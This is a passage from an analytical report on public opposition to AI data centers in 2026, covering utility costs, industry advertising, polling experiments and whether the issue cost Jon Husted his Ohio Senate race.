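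OpenAI will lease the much larger Pike County campus from SB Energy for 20 years. Downs reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised local people "good jobs" and more opportunity for local businesses. If the campus follows the pattern in the Cooper Center's count, about five in six of those jobs will be temporary.

The campus could affect many more people through their electric bills. Its planned 8 gigawatts exceed PJM's entire 6.8-gigawatt shortfall. Taking that much from the grid without adding power plants would more than double the shortfall, but the campus may not increase it at all if it brings enough new plants of its own.

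### Water

A June 2026 report by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce found that Ohio is not at risk of running out of water in the next four years, even if the data center industry grows, but that handling used water is a harder problem, according to WYSU's *Ohio Chamber report says there's enough water for data centers* (2026).

Central Ohio, where most of the data centers are, has more reason to worry about water in the long term. The Chamber's earlier study cited a state forecast of 56 occasions by 2040 when demand for water in the region would exceed supply. It estimated that new water systems would cost $350 million to $455 million over 15 years. The Chamber favors data centers and had no reason to exaggerate the problem. Newer cooling systems that reuse water would help, but local customers could still end up subsidizing the pipes and treatment plants as well.

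### Which complaints hold up

Companies could have answered the weaker complaints with accurate information. The well-founded ones required them, or the state, to do something different:

| Complaint | Verdict | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers raise electric bills | True | A separate capacity auction, or enough new power plants that the companies pay for |
| Taxpayers subsidize them heavily | True | Ending the exemption, or companies giving it up |
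| They create few permanent jobs for the money | True | Smaller tax breaks, since the buildings need few workers |
| Households pay for lines that data centers need | Partly true, and less so under AEP Ohio's tariff | Similar terms at Ohio's other utilities |
| Husted gave them $2.5 billion | Partly true: the sum is too low, but much of it was not his doing | An account of who granted which tax break |
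| They will use up the water | Partly true: a long-term risk in central Ohio, not an immediate one for the state | Limits on water use, and companies paying for new water systems |
| They raised bills by thousands of dollars | Unsupported | The actual figures, which still show an increase |

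## Can advertising change minds about data centers?

Companies were already trying advertising, the committee's remedy, months before it wrote to them. By January 2026 Meta had spent more than $6 million on television ads in state capitals and Washington arguing that data centers create jobs, according to the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026). One ad opened in Altoona, Iowa, a town of 20,000, and moved from a diner to a farm to a high school football field. Meta's choice of capitals suggests that it wanted to reach lawmakers at least as much as residents.

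### Ads in seven states before the memo

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, also set up nonprofits with names such as Oregon Connects, Virginia Connects and Connected Ohio. By late July the nonprofits were running nearly identical 30-second ads in seven states, as Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*. The Oregon version showed a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner, and ended by calling the state's data centers "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't."

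That slogan addressed the question of who pays, which the committee raised three weeks later. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the left-leaning Oregon Center for Public Policy replied that companies committed to paying their costs would not take hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax breaks each year. The same objection could be made to Ohio's sales tax exemption. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, said the campaign's purpose was transparency, but Oregon Connects would not say who was paying for it.

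The ad campaigns were also small. North Carolina Connects spent nearly $370,000 in a month on more than 740 showings, about $500 each, which does not buy many viewers. Federal records showed no television spending yet by Connected Ohio, while Sherrod Brown was spending millions. In Hillsboro, Oregon, where many of the state's data centers are, the city council unanimously approved a 120-day moratorium on 27 July.

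### What changed after the memo

The biggest campaign announced after the leak was Build American AI's, which had about $50 million and included Ohio among its first three states. The group was betting that jobs, lower taxes and an industrial revival would outweigh local anger, Axios reported. At about the same time, the investor Gavin Baker posted a six-part case for data centers on X, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread it. Baker also wanted to require new projects to recycle their cooling water, and he pointed to special utility rates as a way to make data centers pay for the power plants they need.

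Any ads the industry ran had to compete with election ads. By late October, candidates and their allies had aired 579 ads mentioning data centers in battleground races, and virtually all of them were negative, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) noted one exception, in which the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas praised data centers and linked their growth to Governor Greg Abbott.

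In August, President Trump told communities that refusing data centers would leave them poor. About two weeks before the election, he went beyond asking for better public relations and urged developers to pay communities a "dividend". He wrote that unpopular data centers had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck".

Trump's new advice was to change the offer, meaning what residents get or have to pay. A message only tells people about the project. Pollsters have tested both, but they often don't clearly distinguish between them.

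### Polls that ask people whether they were persuaded

The most encouraging results for the industry came from the Rainey Center, a think tank that polled 1,010 registered voters online in May. Only 29% of them had a favorable view of data centers and 48% had an unfavorable one. The pollsters then read out information and asked whether it changed people's views:

| What voters heard | More supportive minus less supportive |
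|---|---|
| Modern data centers recycle their cooling water | +31 points |
| Companies often upgrade local power lines, fund charities and bring jobs | +28 points |
| Companies are required to build their own power supply | +22 points |

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) concludes that opposition rests on "a foundation of misinformation that crumbles when voters get the facts", but its method can't support that. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and they can easily agree that a pleasant fact makes them more supportive. Someone who strongly opposes data centers can also become "somewhat more supportive" and still oppose them. Water was the most successful of the three topics, yet 57% said that the information about it made no difference or that they were unsure. A sounder test would have withheld the information from a random half of the sample.

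Some of the information was also wrong. The companies are not required to build their own power supply, because the ratepayer protection pledge is voluntary. In a separate test of eight arguments, the most effective one included the claim that new data centers bring their own power "instead of drawing from the grid", which only some do. Voters who liked these statements were partly responding to better terms than the companies had offered.

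The same poll partly supports people who blamed the industry's communications. More than two months after the companies signed the pledge at the White House, only 9% of voters had heard that they had done so. But publicity alone would not have satisfied most of the rest. When told that the pledge was voluntary, 61% wanted Congress to make it binding and 15% thought it was sufficient.

In July the Rainey Center polled another 1,017 voters and tested nine arguments against each other in pairs. The jobs argument won 65% of its matchups, and all three national security arguments lost more often than they won, according to *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026). A warning about Americans' data being stored in China did badly even among Republicans. This kind of test helps a company choose between two ads, but the winning ad may still persuade hardly anyone.

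### Randomized tests of messages

Operators of data centers often complain that people hear large figures for water use without any comparisons. In December 2025, Clark and Halsey, researchers at the California Institute of Technology, tested the effect of adding comparisons on 2,247 registered voters. All of them read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month while training an AI model. A randomly chosen third read nothing more. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. The rest also read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter for a month.

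In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) report that more than 60% of participants opposed a local data center, and that the comparisons made little difference. This is reasonably good evidence against the industry's theory about water. It is weaker evidence about electricity, because hearing that a data center uses as much power as 100,000 homes is hardly reassuring. The experiment didn't test the industry's favorite arguments, about jobs, taxes and who pays, which might have done better.

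A German experiment tested an argument closer to the one about China. The researchers reminded some respondents of digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing and data. The reminder raised support for building more data centers "only marginally", according to *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a set of slides for the climate coalition America Is All In, gives an idea of how much political messages usually achieve. The firm tested messages about AI for Democratic candidates for governor. The best, about keeping humans in charge of important decisions, raised support for the candidate by 1.9 points. Two messages attacking data centers raised it by 0.6 points each, less than most of the others. These gains are far smaller than the Rainey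 Center's +31, though they measure support for a candidate rather than for a data center.

Blue Rose's results are also hard to reconcile with the NRSC's claim that Brown's attack was unusually powerful. But Blue Rose published them in March, before much of the rise in opposition to data centers, and did not test an opponent with Jon Husted's record.

Another problem was that people did not trust the industry, which the committee had asked to do the explaining. Only 26% of Blue Rose's respondents trusted big technology companies to protect communities from the harms of data centers, the lowest figure for any group in the survey. By comparison, 66% trusted their own governor.

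Blue Rose also asked people to choose between two statements about taxes. Only 16% agreed that data centers generate "massive" revenue for schools and roads and lower residents' taxes, while 49% agreed that data centers often get large tax breaks and bring too little relief. The rest weren't sure. Both statements are loaded, but the gap is wide. Hart Research's *Recent statewide survey on proposal to end data center tax breaks* (2026) found that 65% of 600 likely voters in Virginia opposed the state's tax breaks, and that a majority still favored ending them after hearing the case for keeping them. An advocacy group published that survey, so the choice of arguments may be biased.

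### What happens when the offer improves

Better terms shifted opinion much more. In an April poll for America Is All In, Global Strategy Group asked 1,003 registered voters about a local data center and then about one that runs on clean energy instead of fossil fuels (*Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally*, 2026). The pollster David Shor asked about a data center that would cut local property taxes by 10%, in a poll that the progressive Revolving Door Project has criticized. In Britain, according to Shah's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026), the Centre for Net Zero asked about developers that pay for batteries in nearby homes and businesses in return for a faster grid connection.

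| Poll | Ordinary data center | Better offer | With the better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Strategy Group | 35% for, 44% against | Clean energy | Supporters ahead by 31 points |
| Shor | 31% for, 44% against | Property taxes 10% lower | 59% for, 18% against |
| Centre for Net Zero | 22% for | Batteries for the neighbors | 67% for, 12% against |

The true effects are probably smaller than these answers suggest. In each question, the company keeps its promise, which real residents cannot count on. The sponsors also had reasons to welcome the answers. America Is All In campaigns for climate action, and the Centre for Net Zero belongs to Octopus Energy, which sells batteries and solar panels to households.

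The German researchers used a method that is harder to bias. They showed people imaginary data centers whose features varied at random, so respondents could not easily guess which feature was being tested. Support still varied a great deal with the project's energy source, its local effects and especially the nationality of its operator. Germans strongly preferred a German or European company to an American or Chinese one. The same people had barely responded to the message about sovereignty, so they seem to have already cared about sovereignty and wanted a project that respected it.

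A worse offer can lose support just as quickly. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, support for a local data center fell by half if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. By the previous section's estimate, data centers' part of the capacity price already cost an Ohio household roughly $11 a month. The comparison is loose because that cost comes from data centers across 13 states, not a single local one. But an ad promising that families won't pay would have reached many families who were already paying.

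Residents may not give a company credit for a real benefit. Shor defended his 10% tax cut by pointing to Loudoun County, Virginia, where the property tax rate fell from 1.285% to 0.805%. Yet 51% of voters there said that data centers were making their tax bills worse, according to a summary of a poll in Development Docket (2026). Some of their bills may have risen because of home values, since a homeowner can pay more at a lower rate if the house has gained enough value. A 10% cut shown as a separate line on the bill might persuade more people than a larger cut they have to calculate themselves.

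### The price of a neighbor's support

In June the University of Virginia surveyed about 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 did not support a local data center. It asked those 2,642 what one-time tax rebate, paid to every resident, would get them to say they supported one. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. In households earning over $150,000 a year, the median was $50,000.

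If people kept to those answers, a $10,000 rebate would persuade half of the 83% who were not supporters. With the existing 17%, nearly 60% would be in favor. The university calculated that the rebate would cost $240 million in a county of median size. By comparison, Ohio had committed $600 million in sales tax exemptions to each of three technology companies' affiliates. The $10,000 checks offered to residents by the project in Pennsylvania matched the median price.

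Cash can also offend people or make them suspicious. In the Centre for Net Zero's focus groups, participants were skeptical of cash compensation but liked equipment they could keep. One called a battery or solar panels "real money, not vague promises", and another said they were "not corporate goodwill that can be withdrawn". This suggests that people prefer equipment because a company can't easily take it back, while payments can stop or leave residents feeling bought. Surveys about rebates don't capture this difference.

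Google tried something like this in Pine Island, Minnesota, a town of 4,000. In February 2026 it announced a data center there and agreed to pay for all the new grid equipment the project needed. It also put $50 million into a utility program that installs small batteries at local businesses. Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor, praises the deal for going further than state law required, but he gives no figures on what the town thought of it.

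Even firm opponents may be open to persuasion. *Public support for novel carbon removal hinges on procedural and distributive fairness*, a study of projects to remove carbon dioxide from the air, found that people who did not want a project near home responded to its design and governance at least as strongly as supporters did. It concludes that these opponents do not reject the technology outright. Carbon removal is less familiar and much less hated than data centers, so the result may not fully apply to them, and the Virginians' 22% suggests a limit.

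### Do people object to the building or to the industry?

Better terms will help less if people dislike the company more than the building. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but treat a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

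Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, had reached the opposite conclusion. In the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, he said people judge data centers like other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens". His survey was earlier, and people may since have come to associate data centers more closely with the industry.

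Ansolabehere's view fits better with the surveys about offers. Offers of wind power or a tax cut moved many people, which should not have happened if they were only judging the AI industry. Views of AI also held steady in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys while opposition to local data centers climbed. But in the Harvard survey, quality of life mattered more to people than electricity prices, so a company that pays its whole power bill may still face opposition if it puts a noisy building beside a playground.

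Industry officials expected to win people over town by town. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, called that a losing battle, because the hostility had become national and few opponents lived near a data center. Someone who lives 50 miles from the nearest site can still vote for a senator, but will not be invited to the site's open house or get a battery from its developer.

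### Did opinion improve after August?

Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, compared a large Pew Research Center survey taken just before the memo, from 20 July to 9 August, with one from January. The share of adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for local jobs had risen from 15% to 24%, and for local tax revenue from 12% to 21%. Jobs and tax revenue had been the industry's best subjects and were still its least damaging. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for quality of life nearby had risen from 30% to 49%.

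Opposition to data centers may already have been close to its peak. In Heatmap Pro's polls, it had reached about 70% in May and rose only to 75% by August, according to NationofChange. Fewer people were left who might turn against data centers, so if opposition stopped rising in the fall, advertising would not necessarily be the reason.

The later national polls are hard to compare with each other or with Heatmap Pro's 75%, because the three pollsters used different questions and samples. At the end of August, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed a data center in their community, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026). In late November, 57% of voters were opposed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. A company could use the three figures to claim that opposition fell 18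 points in three months, but polls taken within weeks of each other in the summer had differed by nearly as much.

Politico offers a better comparison because it has asked the same question since January. That month, 28% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home. In October, 50% did, the highest share yet. The polling showed no sign of the quick repair the committee had asked for, and Adam Carlson's prediction that it was too late for a charm offensive looked sound.

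Even so, the October figure doesn't prove that the advertising failed. Opposition might have risen further without it, and hundreds of attack ads were running at the same time. A campaign that began in three states would also barely change national polls, even if it worked well in Ohio. To find out whether its ads worked, Build American AI could have run them in a random selection of Ohio's television markets and polled in all the markets before and after. That would have left part of the state without its ads in the last weeks of Husted's campaign.

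## Did data centers cost Husted the seat?

Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted 50.2% to 44.9%, a margin of 250,273 votes. The Libertarian Bill Redpath took 2.8%, and Greg Levy, an independent who belongs to a socialist party, took 2.1%. Ohio certified the results on 4 December, the legal deadline, and turnout was 59.2% of registered voters, according to The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026).

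The race looked closer on election night. When CNN projected Brown as the winner at 11:01 p.m., he led by only 48.5% to 46.6% with an estimated 88% of the vote counted, as Stevenson reported. The remaining ballots heavily favored Brown. If Husted had lost two points over a single issue, that would have accounted for his deficit at 11:01 but not for his final one.

Husted lost because of data centers only if the issue moved the margin at least 5.3 points toward Brown. About 125,000 people, or 2.7% of everyone who voted, would have had to switch from Husted to Brown over the issue. If it instead kept Husted's supporters at home or brought out extra voters for Brown, it would have had to affect about 250,000 people. Most voters could have cared about data centers without the issue changing the result, because many of them would have voted the same way anyway.

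### The polls before and after the ads

The NRSC's private polling showed the race tied in mid-August. The Fox News poll of 6–10 August had Brown ahead by 53% to 45%, with inflation the top issue at 40%. An earlier Fox poll had found the same 53% to 45% around 1 June, five weeks before Brown's first ad about data centers. He probably bought most of the airtime that alarmed the committee between the two Fox polls, but his lead in them did not change.

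Three other pollsters also surveyed Ohio both before and after the ads began. They were Tulchin Research, a Democratic firm, the New York Times with Siena University, and Bowling Green State University with YouGov:

| Pollster | Before the first ad | August or September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Brown by 8 (around 1 June) | Brown by 8 (August) | Brown by 7 |
| Tulchin Research | Brown by 4 (June) | Brown by 4 (around 1 August) | – |
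| New York Times and Siena | Husted by 3 (June) | Brown by 3 (late September) | Brown by 5 |
| Bowling Green State and YouGov | Husted by 3 (April) | Brown by 3 (September) | Brown by 6 |

The last two recorded a six-point swing to Brown by September, which the attack could have caused. But their polls were three to five months apart, so fuel prices or the president's standing could have moved voters instead. The two that polled before and after the ads' first month found no movement.

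That does not rule out a modest effect. Fox's August poll had a margin of error of 3 points for each candidate's share and about 6 points for Brown's lead. The margin for the change in his lead between two such polls was more than 8 points, so the ads could have gained him several points without a detectable change in the polls.

Brown's lead seemed to shrink in later polls. He led by an average of 7 points in four public polls between late July and the end of August, but by 1.9 to 3 points in the main polling averages on the eve of the election. Rasmussen Reports' final poll showed a tie, and Emerson College's showed Husted ahead by 2.

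Husted's apparent recovery in the fall fits the memo badly. The committee had expected data centers to dominate the race until the companies repaired their image, which they had not done by October. If data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else, his polling should have worsened. The memo could still be right if other things were helping him, such as the crypto groups' $55 million of late advertising and the usual return of wavering Republicans to their party's candidate. That is plausible, but then the trend in the polls is not evidence that data centers hurt him.

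Much of the tightening in the polls may not have been real. Pollsters usually switch in the fall from all registered voters to those likely to vote, and in Fox's October poll that switch alone cut Brown's lead from 7 points to 5. Several Republican firms also polled the state in the last weeks, and they tended to find a closer race. Brown won by almost exactly the 5 points Fox had found. If Fox's polls were accurate throughout, his lead hardly moved between June and November, while voters saw the ads dozens of times.

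The committee's private poll fits its account better. If Husted was tied on 18 August, as that poll found, he lost five points in the next 11 weeks, with data centers in the news throughout. But none of the four public polls that month showed a tie.

### What voters told the exit pollsters

By October, data centers were a major issue in a race that could determine control of Congress, though candidates had paid them little attention the year before (Gearino, 2026, *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race*). Exit polls are the best evidence that voters also considered the issue important.

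Over half of voters nationally called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, though data centers were not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their own community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition helped Democratic candidates.

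The conclusion may be right, but the pattern does not establish it. Voters can name several major factors, and they often agree with their party about all of them. Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

It is possible to estimate how much. The table combines the exit poll that CNN published for Ohio with the rates of opposition that the UMass Poll found nationally in August:

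| | Share of Ohio voters | Opposed to a local data center | Voted for Brown | Voted for Husted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 31% | 76% | 96% | 2% |
| Independents | 31% | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| Republicans | 39% | 52% | 7% | 90% |

If opponents of data centers had voted like everyone else within each of these groups, Brown would still have won the opponents by about 56% to 39%, and Husted would have won the remaining voters by the same margin. This is a rough estimate, since Ohio's voters may not match the national survey. But Brown could have led by 17 points among opponents even if data centers gained him no votes.

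A better test is whether people broke with their party over the issue. CBS News reported that most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a local data center, but they predominantly voted Republican anyway. In Ohio, the 7% of Republicans who chose Brown were about 2.7% of all voters, almost exactly the number of switchers he needed. Data centers could have decided the election through Republicans alone only if they caused nearly all of those defections. Brown's 25-point lead among independents leaves more room for an effect, since many of them have no party loyalty.

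One in ten of the Ohioans who said they had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 voted for Brown in 2026. Brown had run well ahead of his party's presidential candidate in 2024, so some Trump voters had evidently supported him before data centers were an issue. The ads may therefore not have won over all of the Trump voters who chose him in 2026.

Writing in Talking Points Memo, the UMass researchers suggested that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers were related, and that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses. Their August survey is good evidence that the industry was unpopular with people in both parties, but it covered the whole country and, because it was taken before the election, could at most record how people planned to vote.

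### The AI boosters who lost

Husted was one of several defeated Republicans who had supported the AI industry. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that lawmakers with the strongest pro-AI records were the most likely to lose their seats. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster).

The Senate count is wrong. Newsweek wrote that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The figure reaches 60% only if it includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek mentioned separately because of the AI money behind her campaign. Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the two boosters it named, was a House member running for an open seat, not a defeated senator.

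The House count is right that 13 of the 15 defeated Republicans, or 87%, were boosters, but this means little without knowing how many of the winning Republicans were too. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include about 13. Newsweek's own averages suggest that support was common in the party, with Republicans at 3.64 on data centers and Democrats at 1.97. Because Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, most of the defeated incumbents were bound to be Republicans, whose party was more supportive of data centers.

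A fairer comparison would measure whether boosters lost more often than skeptics among Republicans in equally competitive districts. It would also have to account for candidates like Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost. Newsweek counted him as a booster, though he had introduced the House version of Husted's bill to protect ratepayers. Voters may have punished his record despite the bill, or voted against his party without knowing about his record or the bill.

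### Trump, prices and the sweep

The simplest alternative explanation is Trump's unpopularity. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor in Ohio was that Trump's popularity had "plummeted". He said Trump had "given away the Republican advantage" in the state and that his disapproval rating was 20 points higher than his approval rating.

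The exit poll supports Niven. In Ohio, 57% of voters disapproved of Trump and 41% approved. Brown won 85% of those who disapproved, while Husted won 93% of those who approved, so nearly everyone who voted for Brown disliked the president's performance. Husted's 44.9% of the vote was slightly higher than Trump's approval rating. If data centers had lost him votes on top of those he lost to Trump's unpopularity, he should have done worse than that.

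Data centers could still have hurt Husted indirectly. Trump was their best-known champion, so anger about them could have lowered his approval. But voters had many other reasons to disapprove of him. The Vindicator's *Brown defeats Husted to flip Senate seat* (2026) attributed Brown's opening with rural and working-class voters to Trump's tariffs, the trade war with Canada and the war with Iran, which had sharply raised fuel prices. CBS News' *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) also cited the war, fuel and the cost of living.

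Brown attacked Husted over data centers, the FirstEnergy bribery scandal, in which prosecutors never charged Husted, and donations from Les Wexner, the retail billionaire who once employed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Brown used all three attacks to question whom Husted worked for, and voters saw them in the same months, sometimes in the same commercial break, so it is very hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

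Ohio was also not unusual, as Democrats captured Republican Senate seats in eight states that Trump had carried in 2024. ABC News' *How Democrats flipped the Senate blue* (2026) shows James Talarico winning Texas by 55% to 43% with nearly all votes counted, a much bigger margin than Brown's. Vice President Vance said the "obvious" reason for his party's losses was the Iran war, but voters in ABC's poll were more focused on government corruption and the cost of living.

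Data centers overlapped with both of those concerns, since Brown's ads were about electric bills and tax breaks for large companies. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, credited his victory to "playing up affordability issues", which could include the data center ads. Data centers were therefore part of the most powerful issue of the year, but Brown could have campaigned on prices without them, because most households had already noticed that gasoline and groceries cost more.

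### Did the attack work for other Democrats?

Shortly before the election, some commentators began to argue that the issue was overrated. They cited an NBC News poll in which only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly with voters. After the election, Dave Vorland compared advertising data with the results and posted on X that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who did not.

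All three points come from Christian Britschgi's *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, which defends data centers. Britschgi rejected the points. He thought data centers had mattered a great deal and that voters had punished Trump's party for supporting them, but he also wrote that it would be silly to attribute such a lopsided result to a single issue.

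He fairly replied that 3% was far more than anyone would have found in 2024. It is also large enough to matter, because switches by 2.7% of voters would have decided Ohio. But the people who ranked data centers above war and inflation were probably not mostly Husted supporters looking for a reason to leave him.

Britschgi also argued that data centers were part of the cost-of-living issue, because voters mainly feared they would raise electricity prices. That is only partly right, since people worried about electric bills when pollsters brought them up but seldom ranked them high unprompted.

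He suggested in his answer to Vorland that by November candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer distinguish themselves by opposing them. This is partly true. In August, Axios described candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects. Stanton (2026) reported in *Map Shows Where Data Centers Are Being Built in Ohio* that by October Brown and Husted were both campaigning for guardrails.

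But Britschgi seems not to notice how much he concedes in this reply. If both candidates in a race hold the same position on an issue, even voters who care strongly about it have no reason to prefer either one. The issue then changes what politicians promise but not who wins. Ohio was a partial exception because Husted had a long record of recruiting data centers, and voters could reasonably doubt that he had changed his mind. Britschgi's argument therefore works better for Republicans without such a record, and it doesn't settle whether Husted's record hurt him.

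Vorland's finding may also reflect how difficult the races were. Candidates in difficult races may choose an attack that those in easy races do not need, and Brown was running in a state that usually votes Republican. Unless Vorland accounted for the difficulty of each race, the issue could have helped the Democrats who used it even if they did worse than those who did not.

South Carolina is the best example for the other side. In her "Data Center Darline" ads, the Democrat Annie Andrews presented Senator Darline Graham as the president's puppet, who cared more about his data centers than about living costs. Newsweek called Graham's defeat one of the most shocking results of the night. AI super PACs had spent more on her than on Husted, so she was more exposed in that respect. But Andrews, like Brown, combined the attack with the president and the cost of living, and other Republicans who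 had no data center nickname also lost that night.

Francesca Hong lost the Wisconsin primary for governor despite taking a tougher position on data centers than David Crowley, the other leading candidate. Both were Democrats, so party labels don't affect the comparison. But neither had Husted's history with data centers, so the result is better evidence of how voters respond to promises than of how they respond to records.

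### Husted and the rest of the Republican ticket

The most useful comparison is with other Republicans on the same Ohio ballots. Their voters had lived through the same war, the same prices and the same president, but Brown's ads were aimed at Husted:

| Race | Democrat | Republican | Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Amy Acton, 52.6% | Vivek Ramaswamy, 44.1% | +8.4 |
| US Senate | Sherrod Brown, 50.2% | Jon Husted, 44.9% | +5.3 |
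| Secretary of state | Allison Russo, 50.5% | Robert Sprague, 46.5% | +4.0 |
| US House, 15 districts combined | 51.0% | 47.9% | +3.1 |
| Treasurer | Seth Walsh, 50.8% | Jay Edwards, 49.2% | +1.6 |
| Attorney general | John Kulewicz, 50.6% | Keith Faber, 49.4% | +1.2 |
| Auditor | Annette Blackwell, 49.5% | Frank LaRose, 50.5% | −1.0 |

Husted lost by a smaller margin than Ramaswamy and received about 39,000 more votes. Ramaswamy had never been lieutenant governor, had not recruited data centers for the state and had promised to halt approvals of new ones. His weaker result casts doubt on the idea that being "the face of data centers" was the worst liability for a Republican in Ohio.

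The comparison is imperfect because Ramaswamy had his own weaknesses and Acton may have been a stronger candidate than Brown. Acton had also gone further than Brown by supporting a conditional moratorium, and a governor has more power over data centers than a senator. So the issue could have helped her more than it helped Brown. But that would still undermine the committee's account that the attack was so damaging because of Husted.

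The four lower statewide offices give a better idea of how an ordinary Republican would have done. Democrats led in those races by an average of 1.4 points, and Brown did 3.9 points better than that. That gap reflects everything particular to the Senate race, including Brown's fame, the bribery scandal, Wexner's donations, hundreds of millions of dollars in advertising and data centers. Even if data centers accounted for all of it, Husted would have lost by about 1.4 points without them.

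This is the strongest evidence against the claim that Husted lost because of data centers, but it has two gaps. First, LaRose held on in the auditor's race, so a Republican could win statewide in Ohio in 2026, and a small effect could have decided Husted's race if he would otherwise have matched LaRose. Second, the comparison with the average of the other races would miss any harm that data centers did to Republicans in general, because voters who blamed the whole party would also have pulled down the candidates for treasurer and attorney general.

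Brown's record also suggests that the data center attack was not exceptionally powerful. In 2024 he did 9.5 points better than Ohio's Democratic House candidates combined. In 2026, when he had the data center attack, he did only 2.3 points better, probably because many Ohioans who had once voted for Brown but not for other Democrats now voted for other Democrats too. An exceptionally powerful attack on Husted should have preserved more of Brown's advantage.

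Husted would therefore probably have lost even without the data center issue, though perhaps by less. An effect of one or two points fits the results well. An effect of more than five points is possible only if data centers hurt Republicans throughout the ticket, which nobody has shown.

### How researchers could measure the effect

Statewide totals cannot separate the effect of data centers from that of the national political climate, which was the same for every Ohioan. Researchers need to compare Ohioans who differed in their exposure to data centers but were otherwise alike.

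Researchers could compare places near data centers with places farther away. Niven, who had called Trump the biggest factor, also told Stanton that data centers were a "powerful wedge issue" for Democrats because they "dot ruby red rural counties". If he is right, Brown should have gained more in those counties than in similar ones without a site. Researchers could start with the map in Stanton's article, which shows dozens of large AI campuses in the state. Brown was on the ballot in both 2024 and 2026, so a change in the Democratic vote between those years would not be due to a change in the Democratic candidate.

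Wood County, in northwest Ohio, is an obvious place to look for an effect, because Brown ran an ad there about "one of the largest data centers in the world", which he said was going up because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion". Brown won the county after losing it in 2024. But he also won back five other counties he had lost to Bernie Moreno, and he gained nearly nine points statewide, enough to change the winner in any closely divided county. A better test is whether Wood County moved further toward Brown than its neighbors did.

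Even that could mislead. Companies build where there is land and power, often around growing suburbs, and those places may have been moving toward Democrats for other reasons. Researchers can reduce the problem by using another race on the same ballots. Suppose the margins in two groups of precincts were as follows (the numbers are imaginary):

| Democratic margin | Near a data center | Similar places without one |
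|---|---|---|
| Brown | +9 | +4 |
| Candidate for treasurer | +3 | +1 |
| Brown's advantage | 6 points | 3 points |

Brown did five points better near the data centers, but the Democratic candidate for treasurer also did two points better there, so those places leaned more Democratic overall. The remaining three points are the estimated effect of a nearby data center on Husted in particular. The method would not measure anger at Republicans as a group, or the effect on people who live far from any site but pay higher electric bills or saw the ads.

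Researchers could estimate the effect of the ads by comparing counties on either side of a television market border. Some Ohio counties get their stations from cities in neighboring states, where a campaign may buy less time because most viewers cannot vote in Ohio, so two adjoining counties with similar voters can see very different numbers of ads. If one received 4,000 more rating points of data center ads than the other and moved two percentage points further toward Brown, the ads would have shifted the vote by about half a percentage point per 1,000 rating points. Brown probably bought more of his other ads in the same places, though, so researchers would need counts by subject, like those AdImpact keeps, to separate the effect of the data center ads from that of the others.

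The most direct evidence would come from interviewing the same voters before July and again after the election. Researchers could then compare people of the same party, age and opinion of Trump to see whether those who disliked data centers in June were more likely to stop supporting Husted than those who did not mind them. It is too late to conduct the first interviews, but pollsters who surveyed Ohio in the spring may still have their respondents' contact details.

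## Did politicians turn away from data centers, as the memo warned?

The NRSC told AI companies that if Jon Husted lost "and data centers get the blame", politicians "will not go near the next one". Husted lost, and data centers got some of the blame, whether or not they deserved it. The forecast is hard to check because politicians had been backing away from data centers all summer. A governor who restricted them in July, for example, already knew they were unpopular months before Husted's defeat in November.

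### Who had turned by 18 August

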